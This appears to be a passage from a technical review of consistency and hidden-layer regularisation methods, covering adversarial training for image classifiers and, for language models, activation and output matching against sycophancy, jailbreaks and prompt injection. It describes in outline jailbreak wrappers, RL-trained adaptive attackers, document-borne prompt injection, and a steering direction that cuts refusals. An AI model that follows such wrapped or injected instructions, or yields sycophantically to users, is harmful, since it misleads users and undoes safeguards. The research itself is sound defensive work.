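Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2018) took a different approach in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*. They did not penalise changes in the hidden layers but perturbed those layers directly while training on the usual labels:

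$$\tilde h_l = h_l + \epsilon\, \text{sign}(g_l)$$

Here $g_l$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's activations. The method reuses the gradient saved from the previous batch, so it needs no separate attack and training takes about as much compute as standard training. AT-LR instead attacks the input and penalises the resulting change in the selected layers.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues reported higher accuracy on both clean and adversarial images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and more benefit from perturbing intermediate layers than from perturbing the input alone. However, the method uses gradients saved from the previous batch, which belong to different images and may be closer to structured noise than to the worst perturbation for the current image.

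Rescaling can also neutralise a hidden perturbation of fixed size. If a layer's activations grow and the next layer's weights shrink to match, the perturbation has less effect on the output, but the network is no less sensitive to changes in the input. Normalisation layers can make this harder by keeping activations at a standard scale.

*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) combined attacks on hidden layers with adversarial training. RobustBench lists its WideResNet-34-10 at 49.12% robust accuracy, about five points above the original adversarially trained network of the same architecture. Some of this gain could come from additional training, which also improved later versions of standard adversarial training.

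### The methods side by side

The following table also includes three hidden-layer methods from earlier sections. The compute figures for Jacobian regularisation and the prototype loss come from measured training times, and the others are rough counts of passes. Every method uses labels in its task loss, so "Labels" refers only to their use in the penalty.

| Method | What it penalises | Layers | What the penalty needs | Cost per step | Strongest evaluation passed |
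|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRL-C | Distance between clean and noisy activations | Encoder output and all later layers | Pairs | About 2 | Unfamiliar noise and reverberation in speech |
| Prototype loss | Closeness to the wrong class centres | Three late layers | Labels | About 4 | None under strong attack: 0.28% left under AutoAttack |
| AFA | Contrastive loss on clean and attacked images | Penultimate layer | Pairs, labels, attack | Over 20 | AutoAttack, run by its authors |
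| Deep contractive network | Each layer's own derivatives | All | Only the clean input | A little over 1 for fully connected layers | Marginal gains in later tests |
| Jacobian regularisation | Derivatives of the logits | Whole network | Only the clean input | 1.3 to 2 | PGD and Carlini–Wagner, run by its authors |
| Input-gradient penalty | Gradient of the task loss | Whole network | Labels | Somewhat over 2 | RobustBench evaluation on ImageNet |
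| Stability training | Difference between clean and noisy outputs | Output | Pairs | About 2 | Everyday image distortions |
| Adversarial logit pairing | Distance between clean and attacked logits | Output | Pairs, labels, attack | Attack steps plus 2 | None under strong attack on ImageNet: 0.6% left |
| TRADES | Difference between clean and attacked probabilities | Output | Pairs, attack | About 12 | AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 |
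| Layerwise adversarial training | Task loss with perturbed activations | Several hidden layers | Labels | About 1 | Attacks run by its authors |
| DREG | Each layer's own derivatives | All | Only the clean input | Between 1 and 2 | One dataset with noisy inputs, no attacks |

Most of the methods that need little computation lack strong evidence that they resist attacks, with the input-gradient penalty the clearest exception. For methods that train on attacked images, the amount of computation depends mostly on the number of attack steps. Once the clean and attacked images have both passed through the network, adding a distance at several hidden layers takes very little extra computation, so saving computation is not a strong reason to penalise only one layer.

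### What the leading systems use

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the leading system in RobustBench's April 2026 listing had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. The system, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), is a very large WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set.

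Another system, MeanSparse, scored higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%. MeanSparse takes the leading network after training and inserts an operation that removes small variations in its hidden features. The stronger attack replaced this operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Under this attack, the modified network was slightly less robust than the original. The same thing happened when MeanSparse's developers applied it to another network, whose accuracy fell from 71.07% to 68.94%. Even AutoAttack can therefore overestimate the benefit of a change to the hidden layers.

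More data and larger networks seem to explain much of the recent progress. Park and colleagues got 63.07% by training a WideResNet-28-10 with TRADES and a million synthetic images. The RobustBench entry for *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reached 67.31% with the same architecture and 20 million synthetic images, though training length may also account for part of this gain. A larger network from the same paper reached 70.69% with 50 million synthetic images.

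By comparison, changing the loss made little difference. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024) modifies how training matches output probabilities. With the same architecture and the same number of synthetic images, its system scored 67.73%, 0.42 points higher.

Systems built around hidden-layer losses rank much lower. *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which adds a triplet loss on hidden representations to adversarial training, scored 47.41% with a WideResNet-34-10, 3.4 points above the original adversarial training but 5.7 points below TRADES on the same architecture. This score does not show what a triplet loss would add to a modern recipe. In the one direct test of that kind, Park and colleagues added AFA to a strong recipe and found no gain under AutoAttack.

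RobustBench describes a system's data and architecture but not its full training loss, so one of the leading systems could include a hidden-layer term. But nothing in the listing suggests that such a term explains that system's high rank, and layer penalties appear to contribute little or nothing to the best CIFAR-10 results.

The top results on ImageNet are almost tied. Among the models that Croce and colleagues had made available for download through RobustBench as of May 2026, MIMIR had the highest robust accuracy, 59.68% at a budget of 4/255. MIMIR adds a pretraining stage in which the network reconstructs partly hidden images, with an objective based on how much information its representations contain. An adversarially trained network of the same architecture, from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), reached 59.56%, a difference of six images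 on RobustBench's 5,000-image test. With a smaller architecture, Swin-B, MIMIR was slightly behind, at 55.90% compared with 56.16%. Any benefit from the pretraining objective is too small to see in these comparisons.

Consistency penalties have a clearer role against common corruptions such as blur, fog and compression. For CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists two small residual networks that combine adversarial training with mixing of altered images. The one with a consistency penalty on its outputs reached 89.60% accuracy on corrupted images, and the one without it reached 88.53%, though their architectures differ slightly. On ImageNet corruptions, a standard ResNet-50 scored 39.48%. NoisyMix, which combines stability training with altered images and noise inside the network, scored 53.28% with the same architecture, but the listing does not isolate the effect of stability training.

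## Matching activations across prompts to reduce sycophancy and jailbreaks

A user can surround a request to a language model with text that should not change the answer. If the user mentions liking answer A, many models become more likely to choose A even when it is wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. A jailbreak surrounds a harmful request with text, such as a role-play scenario, that gets the model to comply when it would otherwise refuse.

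In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) treat both problems as failures of consistency. A clean prompt contains only the request, and a wrapped prompt adds text that encourages sycophancy or attempts a jailbreak. The researchers trained models to respond to the wrapped prompt as they would to the clean one, by matching either the outputs or the hidden representations across the two prompts.

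### Matching the outputs

The output version comes from Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers the clean prompt. Fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same response $y$ to the wrapped prompt:

$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid p_{\text{wrapped}})$$

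Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid p)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the response $y$ after the prompt $p$. The target is the model's own response, so nobody has to supply a correct answer. Chua and colleagues had the user suggest a random answer, which was sometimes right. If the suggestion had always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the user proposed.

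Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) made OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo less likely to choose a wrong answer because the prompt pointed to it. On new tasks, a user's suggestion of a particular wrong answer raised the rate at which the model chose it by 23 percentage points before training and 3 points afterwards. In a control model given the same amount of fine-tuning on clean prompts only, the increase was still 16 points. Across eight kinds of bias not in the training data, the average increase fell from 43 points to 27, compared with 38 for the control.

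This generalisation depended on varied training data. When training used only one wording of the suggestion, the average effect of the other biases fell by 20% instead of 37%. BCT also had almost no effect on the model's bias towards one position when comparing two answers, possibly because this bias involves no added text that the model could learn to ignore.

### Matching the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture of these models, keeps a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). Every layer reads these vectors and adds to them, and the running result is the residual stream. Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, penalises the squared distance between the residual streams on the two prompts:

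$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \frac{1}{|T|\,L}\sum_{t \in T}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \big\| h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - \mathrm{sg}\big(h_{\theta_{\text{init}},t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\big) \big\|^2$$

Here $T$ is the set of final tokens that the two prompts share, $L$ is the number of layers, $\theta_{\text{init}}$ denotes the weights before this training began, and $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient. The penalty applies only to the prompt, so training does not need a response.

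To save memory, Irpan and colleagues changed only the weights of the attention layers, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. This restriction makes sense for ACT, because the wrapper can affect a later token's vector only through attention.

The formula gives every layer the same weight, but layers with large activations can dominate the sum. A 10% mismatch adds $20^2 = 400$ at a layer whose vectors have length 200, and only $2^2 = 4$ at one whose vectors have length 20. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports activation magnitudes of 100 to 300 or more, and for this reason multiplies its version of the loss by $10^{-4}$. Irpan and colleagues use the same factor. It scales every layer equally, so it does not balance the layers, unlike the speech method that divides each layer's distance by a scale measured on clean recordings.

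### How a fixed target prevents collapse

ACT has no negative pairs, but giving every prompt the same representation would not reduce its penalty to zero. Suppose the targets for two clean prompts are 2 and 6. Matching each target would give a penalty of zero, while the best single number for both wrapped prompts, 4, would give an average squared distance of 4. Shrinking the representation would not help either, since halving the values to 1 and 3 would give an average of 5.

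ACT's protection against collapse comes more from the frozen weights than from the stop-gradient, because the frozen weights keep the target for each clean prompt the same throughout training. In *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, the target comes from the network being trained, so it can change from one step to the next. That method also needs a small extra network, called a predictor, on one side. Without it, the representations collapsed even with the stop-gradient in place.

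In *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) trained an image network to predict the outputs of a network with fixed random weights. The representations did not collapse, and a simple classifier trained on them reached 18.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 1.4% for the random network's own representations. Their full method, in which the target slowly follows the trained network, reached 74.3%. A fixed target can therefore prevent collapse but still produce weak representations. ACT's targets come from a capable language model, so they are much more useful.

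However, the loss does not keep the trained model's activations on the clean prompt from changing, because only the wrapped prompt passes through the weights being trained. The model could get worse at ordinary requests while the loss falls, so its performance on them needs a separate test.

### Why only the final tokens

Irpan and colleagues first tried to match activations at every token position, but this led to "divergent behavior" in training. They don't explain why, but a likely cause is that most positions in the two prompts don't correspond.

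If the clean prompt is "What is 2+2?" and the wrapped prompt is "A math expert usually answers 5. What is 2+2?", padding the clean prompt on the left lines up the two questions, but it also lines up the sentence about the expert with padding. Matching activations at every position would require the model to represent that sentence as padding. It could not do this fully, because the training leaves the tokens' initial vectors unchanged.

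ACT therefore uses only the longest identical run of tokens at the end of both prompts. In this example, that run is the whole question. The words are the same, so any difference in their activations comes from the text before them.

If a jailbreak adds text after the request, the shared ending may be little more than the markers that close the prompt. One of the role-play jailbreaks in the paper, for example, ends by reminding the model to stay in character. Irpan and colleagues say that ACT is less effective on such jailbreaks, though it still reduced them.

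Even if the activations on the final tokens matched perfectly, the model could still answer differently, because it can attend directly to the wrapper while writing its response. The penalty does not cover the wrapper's activations.

### What replacing activations shows

To check whether matching activations could help, Irpan and colleagues used activation patching. They recorded the model's activations on the clean prompt, then ran the model on the wrapped prompt and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones until the response began.

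The model was Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google whose weights anyone can download. The prompts combined questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, with a user's suggestion of a wrong answer.

| Activations replaced | Sycophancy avoided |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Layer 20 only | 65% |
| All layers | 86% |

The 86% is close to the best possible result. The model answers 61% of the questions correctly when nobody suggests an answer. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would pick each one 13% of the time. A model unaffected by the suggestion would therefore avoid the suggested answer about 87% of the time.

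It is unclear which positions they replaced. According to the paper's text, they replaced all of them, but according to a figure caption and Irpan and colleagues' online summary, they replaced only the shared final tokens. The second version would be much closer to ACT, since it leaves the wrapper's own vectors in place.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that this kind of replacement tests whether the clean activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, not whether they are necessary, and that the results apply only to the kinds of prompt tested. Here, the clean activations were sufficient to remove nearly all the sycophancy, but another intervention might work as well without making the activations match.

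Patching also doesn't show that training can produce the same activations, because patching copies them exactly from the clean prompt, while a trained model has to compute something similar from the wrapped prompt alone. After ACT, Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophancy 64.0% of the time, an improvement about two fifths as large as the one from patching all layers.

The gap between 65% and 86% doesn't establish that a penalty on all layers is better than a penalty on one, either. When the experimenters replace activations only at layer 20, the wrapped prompt's activations at other layers can still affect the response. Training with a penalty at layer 20 would also change the weights of earlier layers, so it could alter many of those activations. Irpan and colleagues report single-layer replacement for only one layer, and another layer might have given a very different result.

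### Results on sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its "thinking" mode switched off. For each method, they tried several learning rates and reported the run that did best on validation data. The first three percentage columns show how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and the last three show its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions.

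| Model | Avoided, untrained | Avoided, ACT | Avoided, BCT | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, ACT | Accuracy, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 58.6% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |

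"Untrained" here means without consistency training. On the Gemma models, ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy by similar amounts, and accuracy usually rose slightly. The rise after ACT is surprising because ACT never trains the model on answers. Irpan and colleagues suggest that learning to ignore irrelevant text may focus the model's attention on the relevant facts.

ACT was much less convincing on Gemini. It raised the avoidance rate by only 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance, and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. BCT raised the avoidance rate by 3.2 points and lowered accuracy by 1.2. The paper's confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs, so small differences between the methods mean little.

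BCT fine-tunes a model on its own responses. When Irpan and colleagues instead fine-tuned Gemini on responses from the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, its accuracy fell to 66.4%. They call this capability staleness, meaning that training on an older model's responses can lower a newer model's ability towards that of the older one. They also argue that if the responses are generated fresh, developers don't have to rewrite the dataset whenever they change how a model should behave.

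### Results on jailbreaks

For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues took harmful requests from the public HarmBench collection and wrapped them in role-play, extra prefixes and suffixes, or long lists of harmless requests. They kept a pair of clean and wrapped requests only if the model refused the clean one and answered the wrapped one. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model.

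The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answered, averaged over two test sets. The paper gives these averages for ACT, BCT and the combination. The other averages below are calculated from the separate results in its appendix. The last column is an average over two sets of harmless requests that look dangerous. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the comparison methods, trains the model to prefer its response to the clean prompt over its response to the wrapped one.

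| Training of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attack success rate | Benign requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| ACT and BCT together | 6.6% | 75.7% |
| DPO | 5.8% | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning on Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses | 12.6% | 85.1% |

ACT removed about a third of the successful attacks and BCT about nine tenths, but BCT also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. The claim that ACT has virtually no effect on such refusals holds up well for the Gemma models. On Gemini, the share of harmless requests answered fell by 5.5 percentage points with ACT, but this could be due to chance because the two test sets contain only 86 and 105 harmless requests.

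Fine-tuning on the older model's responses arguably gave the best compromise. The resulting model answered almost as many benign requests as the ACT model, and attacks succeeded against it only a third as often. The stale data did not visibly reduce helpfulness here, perhaps because Gemini 2.0 Flash is much closer to Gemini 2.5 Flash than GPT-3.5-Turbo is.

The table may also make BCT look more prone to unnecessary refusals than it has to be. Irpan and colleagues chose the learning rate by a score that combined safety and helpfulness, and they mention other BCT settings that gave smaller safety gains but fewer unnecessary refusals. They also left out the usual training examples that teach a model to answer harmless requests that look dangerous. A fair comparison would tune both methods to answer the same share of benign requests, then measure their attack success rates.

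ACT's effect varied greatly between model families. On ClearHarm, one of the two harmful test sets, it lowered the attack success rate from 71.3% to 13.5% for Gemma 2 27B, but only from 76.4% to 56.3% for Gemma 3 27B. BCT lowered the rates to 3.5% and 11.0%, respectively.

A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the responses. On samples weighted towards difficult cases, Irpan and colleagues agreed with 91% of its judgements about harmful answers and 79% of those about refusals of benign requests. Judging errors are therefore unlikely to explain the large gap between ACT and BCT on harmful requests, but they make small differences in the last column less certain.

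The tests included some jailbreaks absent from training, but Irpan and colleagues do not report testing the trained models against adaptive attacks. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) later examined such attacks.

Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. The tested version of Gemini was the stable 2.5 Flash that Google released in June 2025, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5*. TecAdmin's *Gemini 2.5 Pro & Flash Shutdown on 1 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that Google deprecated it on 2 November 2026 and scheduled its shutdown in the Gemini API for 1 December. The attack success rates should not be taken as estimates for current models.

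### Do the two penalties teach the same thing?

ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy by similar amounts, but Irpan and colleagues concluded that the two methods change the model in different ways. They tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B to be less sycophantic. The distance between activations, which is the loss that ACT minimizes, rose during BCT training, and the cross-entropy on BCT's target responses barely fell during ACT training.

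That conclusion is plausible, but the distance could also have risen because BCT shifted the activations on clean and wrapped prompts by the same amount. If the distance is the ACT loss, it compares the trained model with the frozen original, so such a shift could increase it even if the activations on the two prompts stayed as similar to each other as before. Measuring the distance between clean and wrapped activations within the trained model would settle this.

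Cross-entropy is also a strict test of ACT, because BCT rewards the exact wording of one earlier response, while a model can word a refusal or a non-sycophantic answer in many ways. The responses to jailbreaks fit this explanation. After ACT, Gemini more often explained its refusals or played along with a role without giving the harmful information, whereas after BCT it tended to refuse directly.

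Combining ACT and BCT on Gemini did not visibly help. The attack success rate was 6.6%, compared with 5.7% for BCT alone, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the combination was not clearly worse. Irpan and colleagues suspect that BCT's gradient dominated because ACT's penalty weight was so small. Testing several relative weights could show whether matching activations adds anything to matching outputs.

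They had expected ACT to be either too hard to train or much better than BCT, but say they were wrong. In their online summary, they recommend BCT overall, partly because it is simpler to use.

### Updating all layers or only the later half

Irpan and colleagues also tested whether ACT requires updating the whole network. In one version of Gemma 2 2B, they updated only the weights in the second half of the layers. They compared the versions by F1, here the harmonic mean of sycophancy avoidance and MMLU accuracy, which is low if either is low.

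| Layers updated | Sycophancy avoided | MMLU accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.0% | 58.6% | 0.612 |
| Second half | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0.600 |

Updating every layer reduced sycophancy more but lowered accuracy somewhat. The difference in F1 is small and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly, so it is weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that the circuitry behind sycophancy is not confined to later layers.

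This experiment limits which weights training may update without changing which layers the loss penalises. But freezing the weights in the first half also makes the penalty there ineffective. Activations in that half depend on no other weights, so their part of the loss becomes a constant with no gradient. The second version therefore lost both the ability to change the early layers and any useful penalty on them, and the result can't show which of these two changes mattered.

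A direct test would allow every layer to change and vary only the set of penalised layers, while keeping the total penalty comparable.

### What the clean prompt must provide

Both methods assume that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. If it answers a harmful request when asked directly, consistency training can teach it to answer the wrapped version too. Irpan and colleagues avoided this in the jailbreak experiments by keeping only requests that the model originally refused. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* examines how consistency training can reinforce existing bad behaviour.

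Someone also has to decide which text is irrelevant. A claim that a maths expert usually answers 5 is poor evidence that 2+2 is 5, but an expert's opinion may be good evidence on a difficult question. A model that learned to ignore every such remark would be less sycophantic but sometimes less accurate. Ordinary MMLU questions contain no such remarks, so they can't measure this loss of accuracy. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might ignore too much and that they did not test for this exhaustively.

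## Later tests of activation matching in language models

Irpan and colleagues recommended output matching (BCT) over activation matching (ACT) after comparing the two on models that answered without first reasoning at length, mostly behaved well on clean prompts, and faced only fixed jailbreaks. Experiments in 2026 changed each of these conditions, and ACT did better than BCT in several of them.

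### Reasoning models under adaptive attack

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* compares ACT with BCT on five reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. BCT has to train on that whole chain, which can run to thousands of tokens, while ACT trains only on the prompt.

Each training pair consists of a harmful request and a rewritten version that the original model complied with. The two versions generally end in different words, so ACT applies its penalty to about six tokens at the end of the prompt, which close the user's turn and open the model's. Their activations can still carry information about the whole request, because attention gives these tokens access to all earlier ones. Irpan and colleagues had found ACT less effective when the original and jailbreak prompts shared only such a short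 ending.

Because ACT's targets never change, the researchers compute them once and store them. Each training step then needs only one forward and one backward pass, on the rewritten prompt. In a model with 36 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the targets for six tokens contain about 885,000 numbers, which take up less than 2 megabytes at 16 bits each.

Training also leaves the original weights alone. It adds a low-rank adapter (LoRA) to some of the attention matrices:

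$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B A$$

Here $W$ is a frozen $d \times d$ matrix, $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ scales the update. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 64$, the adapter has about 524,000 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million parameters in $W$.

The loss also includes pairs in which both prompts are the same harmless request. These pairs keep the trained model's activations on ordinary prompts close to their original values, which ACT's original loss did not do.

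For the adaptive attack, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate language model against each defended model. They rewarded this attacker for getting harmful answers, and it could revise its prompts based on the target's replies. An attack on a harmful request counted as successful if any of 40 attempts worked. The fixed attack used one prepared prompt per request. The table gives attack success rates.

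| Model | Fixed, untrained | Fixed, ACT | Fixed, BCT | Adaptive, untrained | Adaptive, ACT | Adaptive, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 2.4% | 51.0% | 100% | 14% | 36% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% | 11.2% | 14.3% | 88% | 33% | 57% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 97% | 0% | 15% |

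ACT did at least as well as BCT under every adaptive attack, which is nearly the reverse of the 2025 result on Gemini. But the adaptive attacks were not always strong. Against Qwen3-1.7B trained with BCT, 40 adaptive attempts succeeded on 36% of requests, while a single prepared prompt succeeded on 51%. The adaptive figures are therefore lower bounds on what a good attacker could achieve. None of the attacks used gradients or tried to push the final tokens' activations away from their targets.

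ACT may have done better partly because the researchers adjusted its adapters for each model but used one recipe for BCT. In the jailbreak experiments, BCT's learning rate was half of ACT's. ACT also reduced general ability more, lowering MMLU accuracy by 2.7 to 7.9 percentage points, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 for BCT. The researchers do not report how often the jailbreak-trained models refused harmless requests that look dangerous. Such refusals were BCT's main drawback in 2025.

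The different attack does not fully explain why the results differ from those of 2025, because ACT also did better than BCT against fixed jailbreaks on three of the five models. The models, the training pairs and the tokens penalized all changed at once, so any of them could be the cause.

The same study also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text the model is supposed to process, such as a document. On Qwen3-8B, fixed attacks from the AlpacaFarm collection succeeded 64.8% of the time before training, 0.7% after ACT and 2.5% after BCT. An attacker trained against the defended model, with eight attempts per example, succeeded on 59.3% of examples with ACT and 94.4% with BCT. On Gemma-4-E4B, switching from fixed attacks to a trained attacker raised the success rate from 2.0% to 96.3% with ACT and from 3.1% to 98.1% with BCT. A low success rate for fixed attacks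 was therefore almost no evidence of robustness.

Phi-4-reasoning was the only model that BCT made more resistant to adaptive injections than ACT did, but BCT also reduced its accuracy on ordinary tasks without an injection from 69.6% to 6.7%.

Two other defences did much worse than ACT and BCT against fixed injections on Qwen3-8B, though the comparison put both at a disadvantage. SecAlign trains a model to prefer answers to the legitimate instruction. Attacks on AlpacaFarm still succeeded 56.5% of the time with SecAlign, but its developers had designed it for models that do not reason at length. PromptArmor asks a language model to find and remove injections. It left a 50.2% attack success rate, even counting every attack it flagged as blocked, but it used Qwen3-8B itself as the filter, and a stronger model might have caught more.

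### What ACT changed in the reasoning models

ACT's advantage may come from making the model refuse before it starts to reason. To test this, the researchers replaced the defended models' reasoning with reasoning from the undefended model that led towards a harmful answer. The ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the five BCT models usually complied. BCT had apparently taught them to refuse at the end of a cautious chain of reasoning, so replacing that chain removed much of the protection.

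The researchers then averaged the difference between the ACT model's activations and the original model's at the final tokens, which gave one direction per layer. Adding a large multiple of it to the original Qwen3-8B's activations made the model refuse every jailbreak in the test. Subtracting the same multiple from the ACT model's activations lowered its refusal rate from 96% to about 1%.

On Qwen3-8B, much of ACT's effect seems to be a general shift towards refusal. Adding the direction at that strength also made the untrained model refuse 21% of harmless prompts. On Qwen3-1.7B, false refusals reached 56%, and the experiment worked only in part on the other three models. If ACT mainly pushes a model towards refusing, knowing how often the trained models refuse harmless requests becomes more important.

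### Matching MLPs and attention

ACT compares the residual stream, to which every part of a transformer layer adds its output. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, moved the penalty to the parts themselves. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. For an input vector $x$, the MLP first computes

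$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\, x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\, x)$$

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The MLP penalty uses the cosine similarity between the clean vector $h$ and the wrapped vector $\tilde h$ at each of $n$ shared tokens:

$$L_{\text{MLP}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{l \in S}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\tilde h_{l,t}\cdot h_{l,t}}{\|\tilde h_{l,t}\|\,\|h_{l,t}\|}\right)$$

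The MLP weights stay frozen and only the attention matrices get adapters, so training can reduce this loss only by changing what attention passes to the MLPs.

The attention penalty compares where each attention head looks. For every token, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it. Gautam and colleagues compare the clean weights $p$ with the wrapped weights $q$ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

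$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

Suppose an attention head gives two words weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and adding a wrapper halves these to 0.4 and 0.1, with the other 0.5 going to the wrapper. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the clean and wrapped weights is about 0.22, and its maximum is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The ordinary KL divergence of the wrapped weights from the clean ones would be infinite, because the clean weight on the wrapper is zero. A low attention penalty does not guarantee matching activations, since a head can attend to the same words but extract different information from them.

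Gautam and colleagues trained five models on 4,000 prompts designed to elicit sycophancy. They measured bias as the increase in how often a model chose an answer when the prompt suggested it. The table shows how much of that bias remained, averaged over the models. The last column gives the rate of sycophantic answers on a separate test from Anthropic, where 50% would mean no sycophancy.

| What training matches | Bias left, held-out prompts | Bias left, MMLU | Anthropic's test |
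|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Outputs (BCT) | 78% | 95% | 78% |
| Residual stream (ACT) | 4% | 3% | 80% |
| MLP activations | 19% | 10% | 84% |
| Attention weights | 1.9% | 8.5% | 84% |

Matching activations or attention almost eliminated the bias on prompts similar to the training prompts but reduced it much less on Anthropic's test. The near-zero figures probably depend on the similarity between the test and training prompts.

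BCT's weak result conflicts with the 2025 experiments, in which it reduced sycophancy about as much as ACT. In 2025, BCT raised the rate at which Gemma 3 4B avoided the user's wrong answer from 62.1% to 74.0%, but in the later study the same model's bias on MMLU went from 0.520 to 0.524. A difference in the model therefore cannot explain the conflict, and the training settings are a more likely cause. Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates for each method and kept the best run. Gautam and colleagues used a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ in their ablations, about a seventeenth of the rate used for BCT in the reasoning-model experiments. If their main BCT runs also used $3 \times 10^{-6}$, those models may have trained too little.

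BCT had no visible benefit against jailbreaks either. Attack success on ClearHarm went from 49% to 51% for Gemma 3 27B, while in 2025 BCT had lowered it from 76.4% to 11.0% for the same model. Gautam and colleagues had only 164 training pairs for this model, but the reasoning models improved greatly with about 100, so the small dataset does not fully explain the result.

Matching attention helped on four of the five models and lowered the average attack success rate on ClearHarm from 35% to 27%. The paper's figures for ACT on jailbreaks are unreliable, because one table lists them and another marks the test as not run.

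### Which layers need the penalty

Gautam and colleagues also varied which layers of Gemma 3 4B the penalty covered. Their loss averages over the chosen layers, so covering more layers does not make the total penalty stronger. This avoids the main problem with the comparisons of IRL-E with IRL-C and with the prototype-loss ablation. The default penalizes all layers with equal weights, and each row of the table changes one setting.

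| Setting | Bias with MLP matching | Bias with attention matching |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.532 | 0.517 |
| All layers, equal weights | 0.070 | 0.005 |
| Last half of the layers | 0.092 | 0.010 |
| Last quarter of the layers | 0.108 | below 0.001 |
| All layers, weights rising linearly with depth | 0.074 | 0.022 |
| All layers, weights rising exponentially with depth | 0.072 | 0.022 |

MLP matching worked best when applied to every layer, which removed 87% of the bias, but applying it to only the last quarter of the layers still removed 80%. The MLP figures are all multiples of 0.002, which suggests a test of 500 questions. If so, the gap between these two versions (0.070 and 0.108) is 19 questions, based on one training run of each.

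With attention matching, the last quarter of the layers did best and also had the lowest rate on Anthropic's test, 71.4% compared with 76.6% for all layers. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the useful signal for attention lies in late layers. But the three MMLU figures are so close to zero that the differences between them mean little.

Weighting the layers unequally hardly affected MLP matching. The paper calls the unequal weights "decay", but its formulas give later layers more weight. Linear weighting gives the first half of the network about a quarter of the total weight, but raised the bias only from 0.070 to 0.074. The choice of attention matrices to train mattered more than any choice of layers. Adding adapters to all four kinds of attention matrix, rather than two, lowered the bias from 0.070 to 0.036.

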